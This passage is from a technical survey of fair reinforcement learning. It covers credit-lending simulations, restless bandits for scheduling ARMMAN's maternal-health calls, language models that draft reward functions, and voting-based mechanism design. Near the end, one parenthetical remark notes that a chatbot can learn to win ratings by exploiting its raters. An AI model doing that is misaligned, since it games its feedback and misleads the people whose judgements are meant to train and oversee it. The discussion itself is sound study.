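where ρ is the chance of repayment. A loan therefore helps a borrower, on average, only if ρ is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only when ρ is above four fifths. An unconstrained bank is thus more cautious than a borrower needs to be, and its loans don't lower either group's average score.

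Suppose a small group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 80 have a 50 per cent chance. Without parity, the bank would lend only to the 20, whose scores would rise by an average of 52.5 points. If it lends to 60 per cent of a much larger group, under parity it may also lend to 60 people in the small group, because the profits from the larger group outweigh the losses. The extra 40 borrowers lose an average of 37.5 points. Across all 100 applicants, the average change goes from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 4.5.

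Liu and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. *Equal opportunity*, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, produced about the same change as maximising profit. At a ratio of ten to one, the bank lent so cautiously that neither fairness rule lowered the average.

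Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can improve, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, depending on the circumstances, so these results do not show that parity generally does harm. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, parity can correct some of the resulting shortage of loans. The simulation also follows only one round of lending, and the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points. It assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, whereas Wen and colleagues allow for refused applicants to turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay, which makes wider lending look better.

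Liu and colleagues suggest swapping the objective and the constraint, so that the bank would maximise the improvement in the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. With the four-to-one ratio, it would lend to people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and four fifths, because they benefit on average even though the bank loses money on them. Unlike parity, this approach requires good forecasts of how loans affect borrowers.

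Checking fairness more often doesn't remove the danger that equal decisions may harm people later. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires group fairness at every time step. In experiments reported in the paper's 2022 version, the method produced smaller fairness violations between Black and White people than competing methods did at the same reward for the decision-maker. The experiments measured whether decisions were equal, which Liu and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to what happens to people afterwards.

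### Requirements over the long run

Wen and colleagues apply parity to outcomes over the whole process, and model how each decision changes the applicants. They solve for how often the agent should take each action in each state. The bank's return and the parity condition are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so linear programming can find the best fair policy quickly. This exact method needs a finite set of states and fixed group membership.

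The search used for larger problems is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It was tested on simulated loans with a maximum gap of 0.10 between the groups' loan rates.

| Method | Bank's reward | Gap in loan rates |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement, race not used | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, ignoring how decisions change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity, with those changes modelled | 10.40 | 0.10 |
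| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Modelling the changes brought the gap within the limit and reduced the bank's reward by about 0.3 per cent. The researchers chose several parameters by intuition, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The simulation also counts every loan offer as a good outcome for the applicant, even one that ends in default, although the method allows other measures. A longer horizon therefore answers the objection from Liu and colleagues only if the designer also measures the right outcome.

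An agent that is still learning might treat people unfairly before it knows how its actions affect them. To address this, Satija and colleagues calculate the largest gap that is plausible for each policy given the data so far. The agent may use only policies that keep this gap within the limit, and it chooses the most promising of them. For problems with few states, they prove that with high probability the agent never breaks the limit, while its average loss from learning shrinks towards zero.

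The proof assumes that the designer can supply a policy that is already fair by some margin. Satija and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, but without it, an agent that knows nothing could be unfair in its first episode. For larger problems, their method only approximates the guarantee, and they tested it on simulated robots and navigation tasks rather than decisions about people. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to several tasks and requires the gap between groups to be small in each one. It notes that when the agent's estimates are poor, there may be no policy that meets this requirement.

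Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, object that the methods of both Wen and Satija can still level down, because neither penalises the agent for lowering a group's outcomes to close the gap. Their own reward has three weighted parts, which are the decision-maker's gain, the sum of the two groups' outcomes, and a penalty for the gap between them. If q is the weight on the sum and f the weight on the gap, the last two parts can be rewritten as

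(q + f) × lower outcome + (q − f) × higher outcome

When f is larger than q, the better-off group has a negative weight, so the agent can raise its reward by harming that group. When f equals q, only the worse-off group's outcome affects the reward. Blandin and Kash prove that setting f equal to q never leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than it would be under a policy that serves only the decision-maker, provided the agent finds the best policy for the reward.

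They tested this on a small simulated lender in which one group's credit scores fell even after repayment. An equal-opportunity constraint adapted from Wen and colleagues left both groups with lower scores than profit maximisation did, because the agent made poor decisions for the better-off group to bring its scores down. Several versions of the three-part reward raised both groups' scores. The simulation had only two steps and three possible credit scores, and it discounted the second step by half, while the main analysis assumes no discounting.

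### Constraint or welfare function

The three-part reward is close to a welfare function. When q is larger than f, its last two parts are a form of generalised Gini welfare, which gives the worse-off group more weight. So the choice between constraints and welfare functions is partly a choice of which numbers the designer has to supply.

A floor sets the minimum a group must get, but the exchange rate between groups depends on circumstances. In the original example, the floor of 2 makes a point for B worth 2.5 times a point for A, although the designer never chose that figure. Maximising Nash welfare happens to give the same split of 5 and 2. But suppose B becomes harder to help, and its return falls from 4(1 − x) to 2.5(1 − x).

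| Rule | A's return | B's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| B gets at least 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Nash welfare keeps effort evenly divided and lets B's return fall, whereas the floor protects B and makes A bear the whole loss. The multiplier doubles from 1.5 to 3, so the designer can at least see that the requirement now reduces the objective more.

A floor is easier to defend when its level comes from outside the model, such as from a legal minimum or a contract with a funder. It is also easier for an outsider to check. But it ignores how far below the floor a group would otherwise be, and once the floor is met, the agent simply maximises the total. A designer who cares about inequality at every level of outcome needs a welfare function, perhaps with a floor as well.

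*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) argues that algorithm designers shouldn't dictate what fairness means, and should optimise a welfare function that, ideally, society has agreed on. The same argument applies to the level of a floor. The paper also warns that an agent maximising egalitarian welfare can devote everything to people who are impossible to satisfy, much as it would under an unreachable floor.

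A common compromise adds a separate fairness score to the total. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives the total a weight of 1 − β and fairness a weight of β. Its method adjusts the value estimates of agents that have already learned, so designers can change β without retraining. If fairness is minus the gap in the original example, any β below 0.3 gives A everything and any β above 0.3 gives exact parity. No β reliably produces a split of 5 and 2, but a designer who wants that split can specify it directly with a floor of 2.

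## Sharing a limited resource among many people

Floors and welfare functions change what an agent aims for, but the charity's health worker can still make only ten calls a week. The standard model for sharing out scarce help is the *restless bandit*, named after slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A gambler with a few coins has to choose which machines to play, and in the restless version the machines keep changing whether or not anyone plays them.

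### A price for each person

In the simplest restless bandit, each of N people is in either a good state, such as in contact, or a bad state, such as silent. Each person has four probabilities of being in contact next week, one for each combination of current state and call or no call. The agent can call at most K people a week, and its reward is the number in contact.

In this model nobody's behaviour affects anybody else's. The agent still can't plan for each person separately, because whether to call Asha depends on who else could use the call. It has to plan for everyone together, and the number of joint states doubles with every person added. As Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer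 can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists do not expect a fast general method to exist.

In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a simplification that would let the agent make K calls a week on average, instead of at most K every week. The Lagrangian method can then replace the limit with a penalty for each call, and the agent can decide about each person separately by checking whether the benefit of a call outweighs the penalty. Meshram and Kaza (2025), in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, prove that the problem still separates by person when there are several kinds of help and health workers can't observe people's states directly. They also prove that the relaxed problem's best return is never lower than the original's, so it gives an upper bound for judging practical policies.

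Charging the agent for a call has the same effect on its choices as paying it for not making one. With a payment of λ for not calling, the two options for one person are worth

no call: p₀ + λ + γ[p₀V(contact) + (1 − p₀)V(silent)]

call: p₁ + γ[p₁V(contact) + (1 − p₁)V(silent)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the person's chances of being in contact next week without and with a call, and V is the best expected return from next week's state onwards, including future payments. The options are equally good when

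λ = (p₁ − p₀) × (1 + γ[V(contact) − V(silent)])

This payment is the *Whittle index*. It equals the rise in the person's chance of contact multiplied by the value of contact, which is one point for that week plus any advantage it brings later. V also depends on the payment, so software finds the index by trying a payment, checking which option is better, and narrowing the range. Each week the agent looks up the index for every person's current state and calls the K people with the highest indices.

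The index makes sense only if raising the payment never makes a call more attractive, a condition called *indexability*. If this and some further technical conditions hold, the policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and calls grow in proportion.

### Three people and one call

Suppose only next week matters. The index is then just the rise in the chance of contact, p₁ − p₀.

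| | Chance without a call | Chance with a call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Esther | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Farah | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Without any calls, the expected number in contact is 1.25. Calling Esther raises it to 1.55, while calling Dina or Farah adds almost nothing, so a single call goes to Esther. A second call would go to Dina, who hardly needs it. Farah is the most likely of the three to be silent, but she gets a call only if there are enough for everyone.

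A longer horizon can change the order of priority. Suppose Asha is silent and has a 60 per cent chance of listening next week, or 90 per cent with a call. Once she is listening, she has a 60 per cent chance of listening the week after, whether or not anyone calls. Ben is listening now and has an 80 per cent chance of continuing, or 100 per cent with a call, but if he stops he will never come back. The immediate gain from a call is 0.3 for Asha and 0.2 for Ben. At γ = 0.9, Asha's index is still 0.3, because listening next week does not raise her chance of listening later, but Ben's is about 0.71.

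In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) simulated mixtures of people like these. A rule that looked only one week ahead did worse than choosing at random, while the Whittle index did consistently well. The distinction matters in practice because about 48 per cent of the mothers in their field study had less than a one in five chance of resuming on their own after a silent week.

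The usual index assumes that the programme never ends. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that when the programme has a fixed end date, the index for a given state falls as that date approaches, until it equals the simple gain in the table. An agent that ignored the end date could overvalue long-term benefits that the programme won't last long enough to deliver.

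### ARMMAN's calls to mothers

ARMMAN, a non-profit, runs the programme for mothers in India mentioned earlier. It sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded health advice in one- or two-minute messages, chosen to suit the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90 per cent of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers phone some mothers to encourage them and sort out problems. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time and that staff can make 1,000 of these calls a week.

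Since April 2022, ARMMAN has used a restless bandit system called SAHELI to draw up the weekly call list. Verma and colleagues, some of whom built it, say it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI's reward is the one described earlier, a point each week for each mother who listens.

Nobody knows a new mother's four probabilities when she enrols, and she may leave before anyone could learn them from her own behaviour. In the 2021 field study, Mate and colleagues therefore pooled the records of 4,238 earlier participants:

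1. They grouped mothers by how their listening had changed from week to week without calls.
2. They estimated one set of probabilities for each of 40 groups.
3. They trained a model to predict a new mother's group from details given at registration, such as age, education, income and who owns the phone.

Forty groups with two states each require only 80 index values, which a charity with little computing power can calculate in advance. Grouping mothers by their registration details gave errors about eight times as large. However, this comparison is biased towards the chosen method, which grouped mothers by the same probabilities that the researchers used to measure the error. The effect of a call was harder to estimate because few mothers had ever received one, and the researchers had to fill in missing values for some groups by a rule of thumb. They also stopped the agent from calling the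 same mother again within a set number of weeks.

The agent chose about 225 of the 7,668 mothers each week. In the first week, all the mothers it chose were silent, and they came from only four of the 40 groups. Calling mothers in order of enrolment reached 20 groups, and 64 per cent of those mothers were silent. An index built on income, education and phone ownership can therefore leave out whole sections of the population as well as individuals.

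### What the builders changed

Before SAHELI, the researchers started with a model that predicted which mothers were likely to drop out, but it could flag a large number of mothers at once without showing whom to call this week. Predicted risk is also a poor guide to who would benefit from a call. Ranking by risk would put Farah first, although a call hardly helps her.

The next change was to how the system learns its probabilities. One version of SAHELI trained a neural network to predict each mother's four probabilities as accurately as possible, then calculated the indices from those predictions. But more accurate predictions don't always produce better lists. Suppose a call would raise Esther's chance of contact by 0.30 and Dina's by 0.02. One model predicts 0.60 and 0.02, and another predicts 0.15 and 0.17. The second model has half the total squared error, but its predictions would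 send the call to Dina.

*Decision-focused learning* trains the network on the quality of the list instead. The system predicts the probabilities, calculates the indices, and estimates from past records how much listening the resulting calls would have produced. It then adjusts the network to raise that estimate. Verma and colleagues conclude from field trials that a slightly inaccurate model is far more valuable than an accurate one if it leads to better decisions. The approach still depends on an accurate estimate, and the past records reflect someone else's choices about whom to call.

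Another of their lessons is to track effects beyond measures that are easy to collect, and a later trial surveyed mothers about their health and their use of supplements. This changed how the researchers judged the system, but not its reward, which remained the total amount of listening. (Other researchers have used language models to let staff steer such systems towards particular priorities.)

*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (Lalan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for Kilkari, a larger ARMMAN programme. The reward is a different measure of listening, the length of time a mother listens each week. Kilkari serves about 3.2 million women at once and has none of the registration details that SAHELI relies on, so the system forecasts from each woman's listening history.

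Lalan and colleagues also question SAHELI's assumption that what happens next week depends only on what happens this week. A model that used the previous six weeks fitted Kilkari's records up to 15 per cent better by a standard measure. Some of that improvement may come simply from having more parameters to fit, since a model with a longer memory has more of them.

The system ranks women by how many weeks they would keep listening above some threshold after one visit or reminder, divided by how many weeks they would without it. A woman whose listening would last three weeks instead of one scores 3, and one whose listening would last 20 weeks instead of ten scores 2. The first woman ranks higher, although helping the second would probably add more listening time, which is the stated reward. Kilkari automatically removes women who listen to too little for six weeks, so there is a reason to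 prioritise those who would soon stop listening, but a designer who wants urgency to count should include it in the reward.

### Rules that spread the calls

Li and Varakantham simulated 100 people over 100 steps, with help available for ten people at each step. That gave the agent 1,000 chances to help someone, but almost half of the people never got help under a policy based on the Whittle index. They describe a trap in which people who get no help fall into a bad state, where help achieves little, so the policy keeps selecting others.

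The most direct remedy is to require the agent to help each person at some minimum rate. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), takes this approach. Killian and colleagues object that equal attention doesn't produce equal outcomes, because it can send help to people who would do well anyway. If Dina, Esther and Farah must each have at least a 20 per cent chance of getting the call, the expected gain falls from 0.30 to 0.19, and Farah's chance of contact rises only from 0.05 to 0.052.

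Li and Varakantham's later proposal, *soft fairness*, adapts the 2017 rule of Jabbari and colleagues against favouring a choice with lower long-term value. That rule alone would let an agent call Esther every time, so the protection for people like Farah comes from the method, a lottery in which each person's weight is

exp(c × long-run gain from help)

A small c gives nearly equal chances, while a very large c gives the help to whoever gains most.

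In a simulation based on patients who use breathing machines for sleep apnoea, soft fairness achieved 93 per cent of the benefit of a policy with no fairness requirement, and choosing people completely at random achieved 79 per cent. The patients were much alike, so it mattered little who got help. Fairness could reduce the benefit far more where people differ as much as Dina, Esther and Farah.

Killian and colleagues target outcomes instead of attention. Their method divides the weekly budget between groups the designer named, then uses the Whittle index to choose people within each group. For egalitarian welfare, it gives each unit of budget in turn to the group with the lowest average outcome. For Nash welfare, it gives each unit to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest proportion.

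Nash welfare needs a correction when groups differ in size. Suppose everyone would have one week of contact without help, and each call adds one week. A call raises the total of a group of five by 20 per cent but the total of a group of 25 by only 4 per cent, so maximising Nash welfare gives the small group calls first. Dividing each total by the group's size leaves these percentages unchanged. Killian and colleagues instead copy members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, divide the budget, and scale each group's share to match the group's real size.

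The table applies each rule to the single call, treating Dina, Esther and Farah as groups of one.

| Rule | Chance of the call (Dina, Esther, Farah) | Expected gain in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.30 |
| At least a 20% chance each | 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.19 |
| Soft fairness with c = 10 | 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.27 |
| Nash welfare | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.30 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.01 |

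Nash welfare chooses Esther because a call doubles her chance of contact. Egalitarian welfare chooses Farah and gives up nearly all of the benefit.

A simulation by Killian and colleagues shows the same weakness. With 20 units of help for 100 people, egalitarian welfare made outcomes about 20 times more equal than maximising the total did, with almost no loss in the total. With 33 units, it gave the extra help to two groups that hardly responded, and the loss in the total was larger. The corrected Nash method avoided most of that waste.

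In their simulation of a maternal health programme, the fairer policies reduced efficiency by at most 15 per cent and made outcomes two to four times more equal. The 15 per cent isn't comparable with the 93 per cent for soft fairness, because Li and Varakantham counted only the benefit of help, whereas Killian and colleagues reported total reward, which includes contact that would have happened anyway. In the three-person example, a 15 per cent fall from the best total of 1.55 would cancel more than three quarters of the call's benefit. Killian and colleagues' method also gives individuals no guarantee of help, because ranking by the index can still leave out the same people within each group every week.

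### One call each

ARMMAN's programme is so large that a mother receives at most one call. At 1,000 calls a week, a full year would reach no more than 52,000 mothers. Xiong and colleagues point out that calling a mother this week therefore rules out calling her later. The ordinary index can rank her highest this week even when a call next month would do more good.

Their method gives every state a duplicate. A person who has received help moves to the duplicate states, where further help has no effect, so a planner gains nothing by choosing that person again. The method then solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which the weekly limit holds only on average, and uses the result to rank people for each week.

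In one simulation of sleep apnoea patients, the ordinary Whittle index achieved only 46 per cent of the best possible reward, but in nine other comparisons in the paper it achieved between 73 and 91 per cent of an upper limit on the reward. Xiong and colleagues describe their method as within 3 per cent of the optimum in every setting, but their results support this in seven of the nine. In the other two, with groups of two and ten similar people, the method fell about 16 and 5 per cent short of the upper limit, although the true optimum may be below that limit. Simply adding the duplicate states to the Whittle index worked as well as their method for sleep apnoea but less well in most of the maternal health settings.

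Xiong and colleagues suggest that organisers might also limit each person to one call for the sake of equal treatment. This stops the agent from giving Esther repeated calls, but it doesn't guarantee Farah one, because there may always be enough people like Esther who haven't had theirs.

### When one choice affects several people

The Whittle index also assumes that each action helps one person and that the agent can pick any K people. Xu, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions for Coupled Restless Bandits*, describe four situations where this fails:

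- A radio campaign or a set of fliers reaches many people at once, and one person may respond to several campaigns together.
- Volunteers and patients must be free at the same time.
- Each worker has a limited capacity, and some patients take more of it than others.
- A worker who visits homes must follow a route of limited length.

Suppose a health worker can spend the day visiting either one remote patient with an index of 0.5 or three neighbours with indices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A worker who starts with the highest index will visit the remote patient, even though the neighbours' indices add up to 0.8.

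Xu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the long-term value of a whole plan, such as a route, from everyone's current state. There are too many routes to score one by one, so they convert the network into linear equations and yes-or-no variables, which let an optimisation program search for the best plan within the practical limits. Training repeats this search many times, which makes it much slower than looking up an index. In simulations of the four problems, the method outperformed existing ones by an average of 24.8 per cent.

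The reward in these simulations is still a plain sum over people, but the program accepts any requirement a designer can write as a linear condition on each plan. For example, a charity could also require that at least three of its ten weekly calls go to people who share a phone.

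## Where the priorities come from

Before a designer can give older mothers extra weight in the reward, or reserve three of the ten weekly calls for people who share a phone, somebody has to decide that these groups should have priority. That decision might come from a manager's written request, a vote, or the ratings of many users. In each case software has to turn what people asked for into numbers, and the numbers may not match what they meant.

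### From a written request to reward code

Suppose a manager at the charity asks the team to prioritise low-income and older mothers. The agent normally earns 1 point a week for each mother in contact. If it earns 3 points for a low-income mother, her Whittle index triples and she moves up the call list, but she still may not get a call. In the earlier example, tripling Farah's index from 0.01 to 0.03 leaves her well behind Esther at 0.30.

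Even a short request can fit several reward functions. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives two for a request of this kind. One rewards contact only with people who fit both descriptions, and the other gives a point for each description that fits. The last column of the table adds the usual point for contact to the second function.

| Mother | Must fit both | A point for each | A point for each, plus the usual point |
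|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income and older | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Low-income only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Older only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the usual point, the agent earns no reward for keeping a mother in contact if she fits neither description, which the manager probably didn't intend.

The *Decision-Language Model*, which Behari and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to write the reward:

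1. The language model reads a description of the programme, a list of the characteristics on record and the manager's request, then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code.
2. The system simulates the calls that each candidate would lead to, and records total contact by age, income and education.
3. The language model reads these results and picks the candidate that seems to fit the request best.
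4. The system adds that candidate to the instructions and repeats the process.

The simulation helps because it is hard to tell from a line of code who will get the calls. But the language model still makes the final choice, and Verma and colleagues found its choices erratic. It sometimes strongly favoured one of the two groups in the request, and sometimes chose a candidate when another was at least as good for both groups and better for one. In another case, a request to prioritise low-income mothers reduced contact among highly educated mothers, which nobody had asked for.

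### Scoring each part of the request

Verma and colleagues' own system, the *Social Choice Language Model*, still uses a language model to write candidates but selects one by an explicit rule:

1. It runs the same search and keeps every candidate, which in the tests meant four from each of five rounds.
2. It simulates the policy that each candidate would produce.
3. It splits the request into clauses, such as "prioritise older mothers", and obtains a separate reward function for each clause alone. A candidate's score on a clause is the percentage by which its policy beats the normal policy on that function.
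4. It combines the scores using a welfare function that the user has chosen, and returns the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose one candidate scores 20 on the low-income clause and 2 on the older clause, while another scores 10 and 9. Utilitarian welfare selects the first, because its total is 22 and the other's is 19. Nash and egalitarian welfare both select the second. The user can see how each option would affect each group and which rule determined the choice.

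The welfare function in this system combines scores for clauses rather than for individual mothers, so a clause about 50 mothers counts as much as a clause about 500 unless the user chooses to weight them differently. Nash welfare multiplies these scores, which are percentage changes and can be negative. If one candidate scores −5 on both clauses and another scores 4 on both, the raw products are 25 and 16, so the harmful candidate would win. A designer has to shift the scores above zero first, which again means choosing a zero point.

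Simulated scores are estimates, but errors in them have a limited effect. Verma and colleagues prove that, when scores are positive and every estimate lies between α and 1/α times the true score, the selected candidate achieves at least α² of the best welfare in the pool. At α = 0.9, that is 81 per cent.

### What the test measured

The main test used records from ARMMAN's programme for mothers. Each simulation covered 2,100 mothers over 12 weekly steps, with 210 calls a week. The mothers' characteristics and their listening behaviour without calls came from the records, but the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially because so few mothers had received one.

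They tried six requests that named one group and 12 that named two. In some runs they added clauses asking the system not to shift contact between groups on any characteristic the request didn't mention. The table gives the percentage gain in contact for the prioritised groups, summed when there were two. Unintended shift measures how much contact moved between levels of the other characteristics, and how far.

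| System | Clauses against other shifts | Summed gain | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The widest contrast, 15.4 per cent against 6.8 and 0.099 against 0.302, isn't a like-for-like comparison, because only one of the two systems had the extra clauses. When both requests included those clauses, the newer system did much better on both measures. When neither did, it roughly doubled the gain but caused about as much unintended shift as the older one. A careful selection rule therefore protects other groups only if the request includes that protection.

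Adding the clauses also raised the newer system's gain from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent, although one would expect the extra goals to compete with the original request. Given the reported margins of error, the rise could be due to chance.

In a related test on requests that named two groups, the newer system beat the older one on both the summed gain and the smaller of the two gains, whichever welfare function the user chose. A version that needed less computation asked a language model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause instead of calculating the scores by simulation. It did worse than the simulation-based version but better than the Decision-Language Model.

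All of these results depend on the artificial effects of calls. The simulations that scored the candidates and those that measured the final gains used the same effects, so the test measures how well the system selects when its model of what calls do is correct, not how much more real mothers would listen.

### Smaller models and safer rewards

Repeated simulation is slow, and a charity may not want to send sensitive records to a company's language model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, therefore trained a small open model to write a reward function in one attempt. They trained it on 9,500 pairs of reward functions written for 190 requests. Another language model judged which function in each pair had the better simulated results, and each judgement was repeated ten times to give a measure of confidence.

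The training method allows for error in these judgements. If the judge prefers one function with probability q, it uses a range of probabilities within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where a larger ρ makes training more cautious. At ρ = 0.1, an even split becomes a range of 34 to 66 per cent, and a 90 per cent preference becomes 81 to 99 per cent. The method trains on the end of the range that least favours the function the model currently ranks higher, which discourages confident predictions where the judge was unsure.

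The small model takes the same time to write a reward for any number of mothers, whereas the Decision-Language Model takes longer as the population grows. Every version of the small model scored lower than the Decision-Language Model, though Kim and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The best version earned 5,905 points under reward functions written by people, against 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model and 5,707 for the best ordinary fine-tuning result. Oddly, most versions improved when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training judgements. They suggest that the judgements were already noisy and that the extra noise stopped the model from learning accidental patterns.

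One example shows why staff should read the code. The request was to favour both young and elderly mothers, and it did not mention education or income. The more cautious model gave extra points for age but also for low education. Ordinary fine-tuning produced code that added points for low income as well.

Xiong and Tambe (2025) object in *VORTEX* that the earlier systems can replace an objective that an organisation spent years developing. This objection is a little unfair to the Social Choice Language Model, which lets a user add total contact as another clause, though again the user has to think of it. VORTEX always keeps the original reward, and a language model writes only a bonus that is added to it. After each round, the language model describes how the last two sets of results differ, for instance that total contact fell slightly while coverage of a group rose, and the system uses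 these comments to revise the bonus.

The user doesn't have to choose a numerical weight, because the language model sets one through the size of the bonus, which determines how much "slightly more" means. The bonus must also depend on what the agent does. If a bonus were added for every older mother on the list whether or not the agent called her, it couldn't change the policy. The formula in *VORTEX* makes the bonus depend only on a person's characteristics, so anyone using it would have to make the bonus depend on the agent's action too.

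### A rule trained to win votes

With these systems, the person who writes the request sets the priorities, and the mothers have no say. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program to produce a rule that the people living under it would vote for.

Their setting was an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the version of the game. Players chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

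The researchers compared three familiar rules. The *strict egalitarian* rule splits the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player puts in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed. If the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each contribute their only 2 coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

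| Rule | Payout to the richest player | Payout to each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, so each player earns more by contributing nothing and sharing what others put in. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the example ends the round with 7.5 coins, less than the 10 she started with. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone.

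To look for a better rule, Koster and colleagues first collected thousands of records of people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions. They also modelled how people vote:

chance of voting for rule A over rule B = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

Here a and b are the player's total payouts under the two rules, each divided by the number of coins the player received per round. A reinforcement learning agent then designed a rule, with the expected number of votes from the simulated players as its reward. In training, the agent's rule competed against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament against a wide range of alternatives. The researchers then tested the new rule on new people and used their data to improve the simulated players for another round of training.

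This reward still contains a welfare function. An extra coin changes the figure five times as much for a player with 2 coins as for a player with 10. Once a player is almost certain to vote for the rule, giving them more coins hardly raises the reward. The researchers still had to choose a voting model, but they fitted it to people's votes in pilot games, so they didn't have to choose these weights on ethical grounds.

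New groups of four played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote strategically.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% |
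| Human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The learned rule also compensated players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When inequality was greatest, it won 47.4 per cent of the vote and had no clear lead over the liberal egalitarian rule.

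The rule trained on self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players when the starting amounts were unequal. The richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off, including the three of the four voters the rule had favoured. The minority had some protection in this game because the majority needed its coins.

Most minorities don't have that protection. If the helpline's 100 people voted between its two earlier policies, the 80 with their own phones might outvote the 20 who share one, and contact in the smaller group would fall from 12 people to 5. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider the problem less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. One such protection would be a floor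 for each group, but setting its level by vote would raise the same problem.

### Ratings as votes

Chatbot developers rarely hold elections, but the comparisons they collect from raters work like votes. The model that predicts raters' judgements, called a *reward model*, gives each answer a score u such that

chance that a rater prefers a to b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula treats disagreement between people as random variation around one shared opinion. (A chatbot can also learn to win ratings by exploiting its raters.)

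Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this pooling produces scores that rank answers by their *Borda count*, if there is enough data and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. In elections, an option's Borda count goes up by one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. For a chatbot, an answer's Borda count amounts to the average share of comparisons it wins against each of the other answers.

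Suppose 60 of 100 raters like brisk answers best, then patient ones, then rambling ones. The other 40 like patient answers best, then rambling ones, then brisk ones.

| Answer | Wins against brisk | Wins against patient | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Patient | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brisk answer beats each of the others in a direct comparison, but the patient answer has the higher average and gets the higher score. The fitted reward model would predict that 58 per cent of raters prefer the patient answer to the brisk one, but 60 per cent actually prefer the brisk one. If the developers had left out the rambling answer, the brisk answer would have scored higher.

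Raters can exploit this. If 21 of the 60 people who like brisk answers falsely say they prefer the rambling answer to the patient one, the patient answer's average drops to 59.5 per cent and the brisk answer wins.

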